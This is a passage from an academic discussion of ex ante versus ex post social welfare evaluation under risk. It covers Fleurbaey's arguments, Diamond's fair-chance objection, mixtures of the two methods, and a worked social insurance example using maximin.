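Fleurbaey gives the best argument for evaluating outcomes ex post. Someone who shared the planner's values and knew how the coin would land would choose 400 for each person, whichever way it landed, and the planner can work this out without seeing the coin. In his example of a planner who ignores such knowledge, climate change will either help the far north and south and harm the tropics, or do the reverse. Either result is much worse than no change, but a planner using the ex ante method will count no harm if nobody's expected utility falls.

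Defenders of the ex ante method start from Diamond's objection to Harsanyi. Diamond thought tossing the coin is better than simply giving Ann the prize because it gives Bob "a fair shake". Critics answer that once Ann has won, the planner should toss again by the same reasoning, since that would make expected utilities equal once more. Fleurbaey reports Epstein and Segal's reply that the planner can calculate expected utilities at one relevant time and remember that the toss has taken place. This removes the inconsistency but doesn't help with the climate example, in which the planner makes only one decision.

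Fleurbaey replies to Diamond that if losing after a fair toss is better than losing without one, the utilities should include the difference. Suppose a fair chance is worth 0.1 to the loser. The coin toss then gives (1, 0.1) or (0.1, 1) and scores 0.325 ex post, which is between the scores for shared fate and a certain win for Ann. The ex post method can therefore distinguish all three policies too. But deciding how much a fair chance is worth to someone who lost is at least as hard as choosing the weights in a mixture.

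Fleurbaey also limits the charge of paternalism. An ex post planner who maximises the expected sum of square roots of utilities prefers 0.36 for both people to an even chance that both get 1 or both get 0, because √0.36 = 0.6 is more than 0.5. Both people have higher expected utility from the gamble, and it creates no inequality, so the planner has no egalitarian reason to overrule them. Fleurbaey avoids this by replacing each state's distribution with the equal utility level that is just as good, then taking the expected value of those levels.

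The proof assumes that a policy at least as good as another in every state is also at least as good overall. Replacing each state's utilities with the equal level that is just as good therefore does not change the policy's value. Everyone then faces the same gamble, and the planner ranks such gambles by their common expected utility. A Choquet score is already this equal level, so an ex post Choquet rule meets Fleurbaey's requirement. The rule overrides people's expected utilities only when risk creates inequality.

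Fleurbaey objects that mixing the methods combines their drawbacks, and Hayashi and Lombardi agree. In Adler and Sanchirico's example, an equal mixture values the gamble at 337.5, so it picks a certain 400 for each person although both people prefer the gamble. If the certain amount were only 300, the mixture would pick the gamble, although either result of the gamble scores only 225. The mixture thus violates each principle in some cases, whereas each pure method always respects one of them.

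Supporters of mixtures can reply that this is unavoidable for any certain amount between 225 and 450, because people's expected utilities favour the gamble while the results in each state favour the certain amount. The mixture compromises by letting expected utilities decide below 337.5 and results decide above it, but its supporters need a reason for dividing the cases there.

### Proposals since 2020

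Utilitarians can use this dispute to argue for adding utilities. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) derives expectational total utilitarianism from dominance over states for society and stochastic dominance for individuals, together with other axioms. Stochastic dominance compares people's chances of reaching each level of utility. Ann and Bob each have an even chance of 1 under both shared fate and the coin toss, so these conditions make the two policies equally good. If it doesn't matter who gets which utility, dominance over states makes the coin toss as good as a certain win for Ann. An egalitarian who thinks no two of the three policies are equally good must reject a premise behind each of these equalities.

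*Universal social welfare orderings and risk*, a 2025 article by Fleurbaey and Zuber, extends the problem to policies that affect people who may never exist and whose preferences are unknown. It starts from the observation that no social ranking satisfies all of the minimal requirements of fairness, social rationality and respect for people's preferences before the outcome is known. One of its three solutions drops the last requirement, which leads to fair ex post rules. In *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) work on a problem that Fleurbaey had left open, how to include fair chances in an ex post evaluation.

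Mongin and Pivato defend mixtures of the ex ante and ex post rules as the best version of Rawls's difference principle under uncertainty. By one measure, the ex post rule is the more egalitarian of the two, because its larger set of weights makes it more favourable to a table with the same amount in every entry. But they reject this measure as a guide because it ignores how a person's misfortune in one state relates to what that person gets in other states and to what other people get. Their main axiom for mixtures requires the overall ranking to favour a policy whenever both the ex ante and ex post rankings do. Combined with Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, this gives an average of the two rules with a fixed weight.

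Social insurance illustrates the choice between applying maximin ex ante and ex post. Suppose the bad state has a probability of 0.3. Without insurance, person 1 loses 1 in the bad state and gains 4 in the good one, while person 2 gets 2.5 in both. With insurance, person 1 gets 1 in the bad state and 3 in the good one, while person 2 gets 2 in both. Ex ante maximin takes the lower of the two expected utilities, which is 2.5 without insurance and 2 with it, so it ranks no insurance higher. Ex post maximin takes the lower utility in each state and then averages across states, which gives 1.45 without insurance and 1.7 with it, so the ranking reverses.

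Insurance lowers both people's expected income, from 2.5 each to 2.4 and 2, so only what happens in the bad state can justify it. If the ex ante and ex post scores get equal weight, insurance scores 1.85 and no insurance scores 1.975. Insurance scores higher only if the ex ante score gets less than a third of the weight. Mongin and Pivato regard this flexibility as an advantage, but their axioms don't fix the weight, so the planner's choice of weight determines whether person 1 gets insurance.
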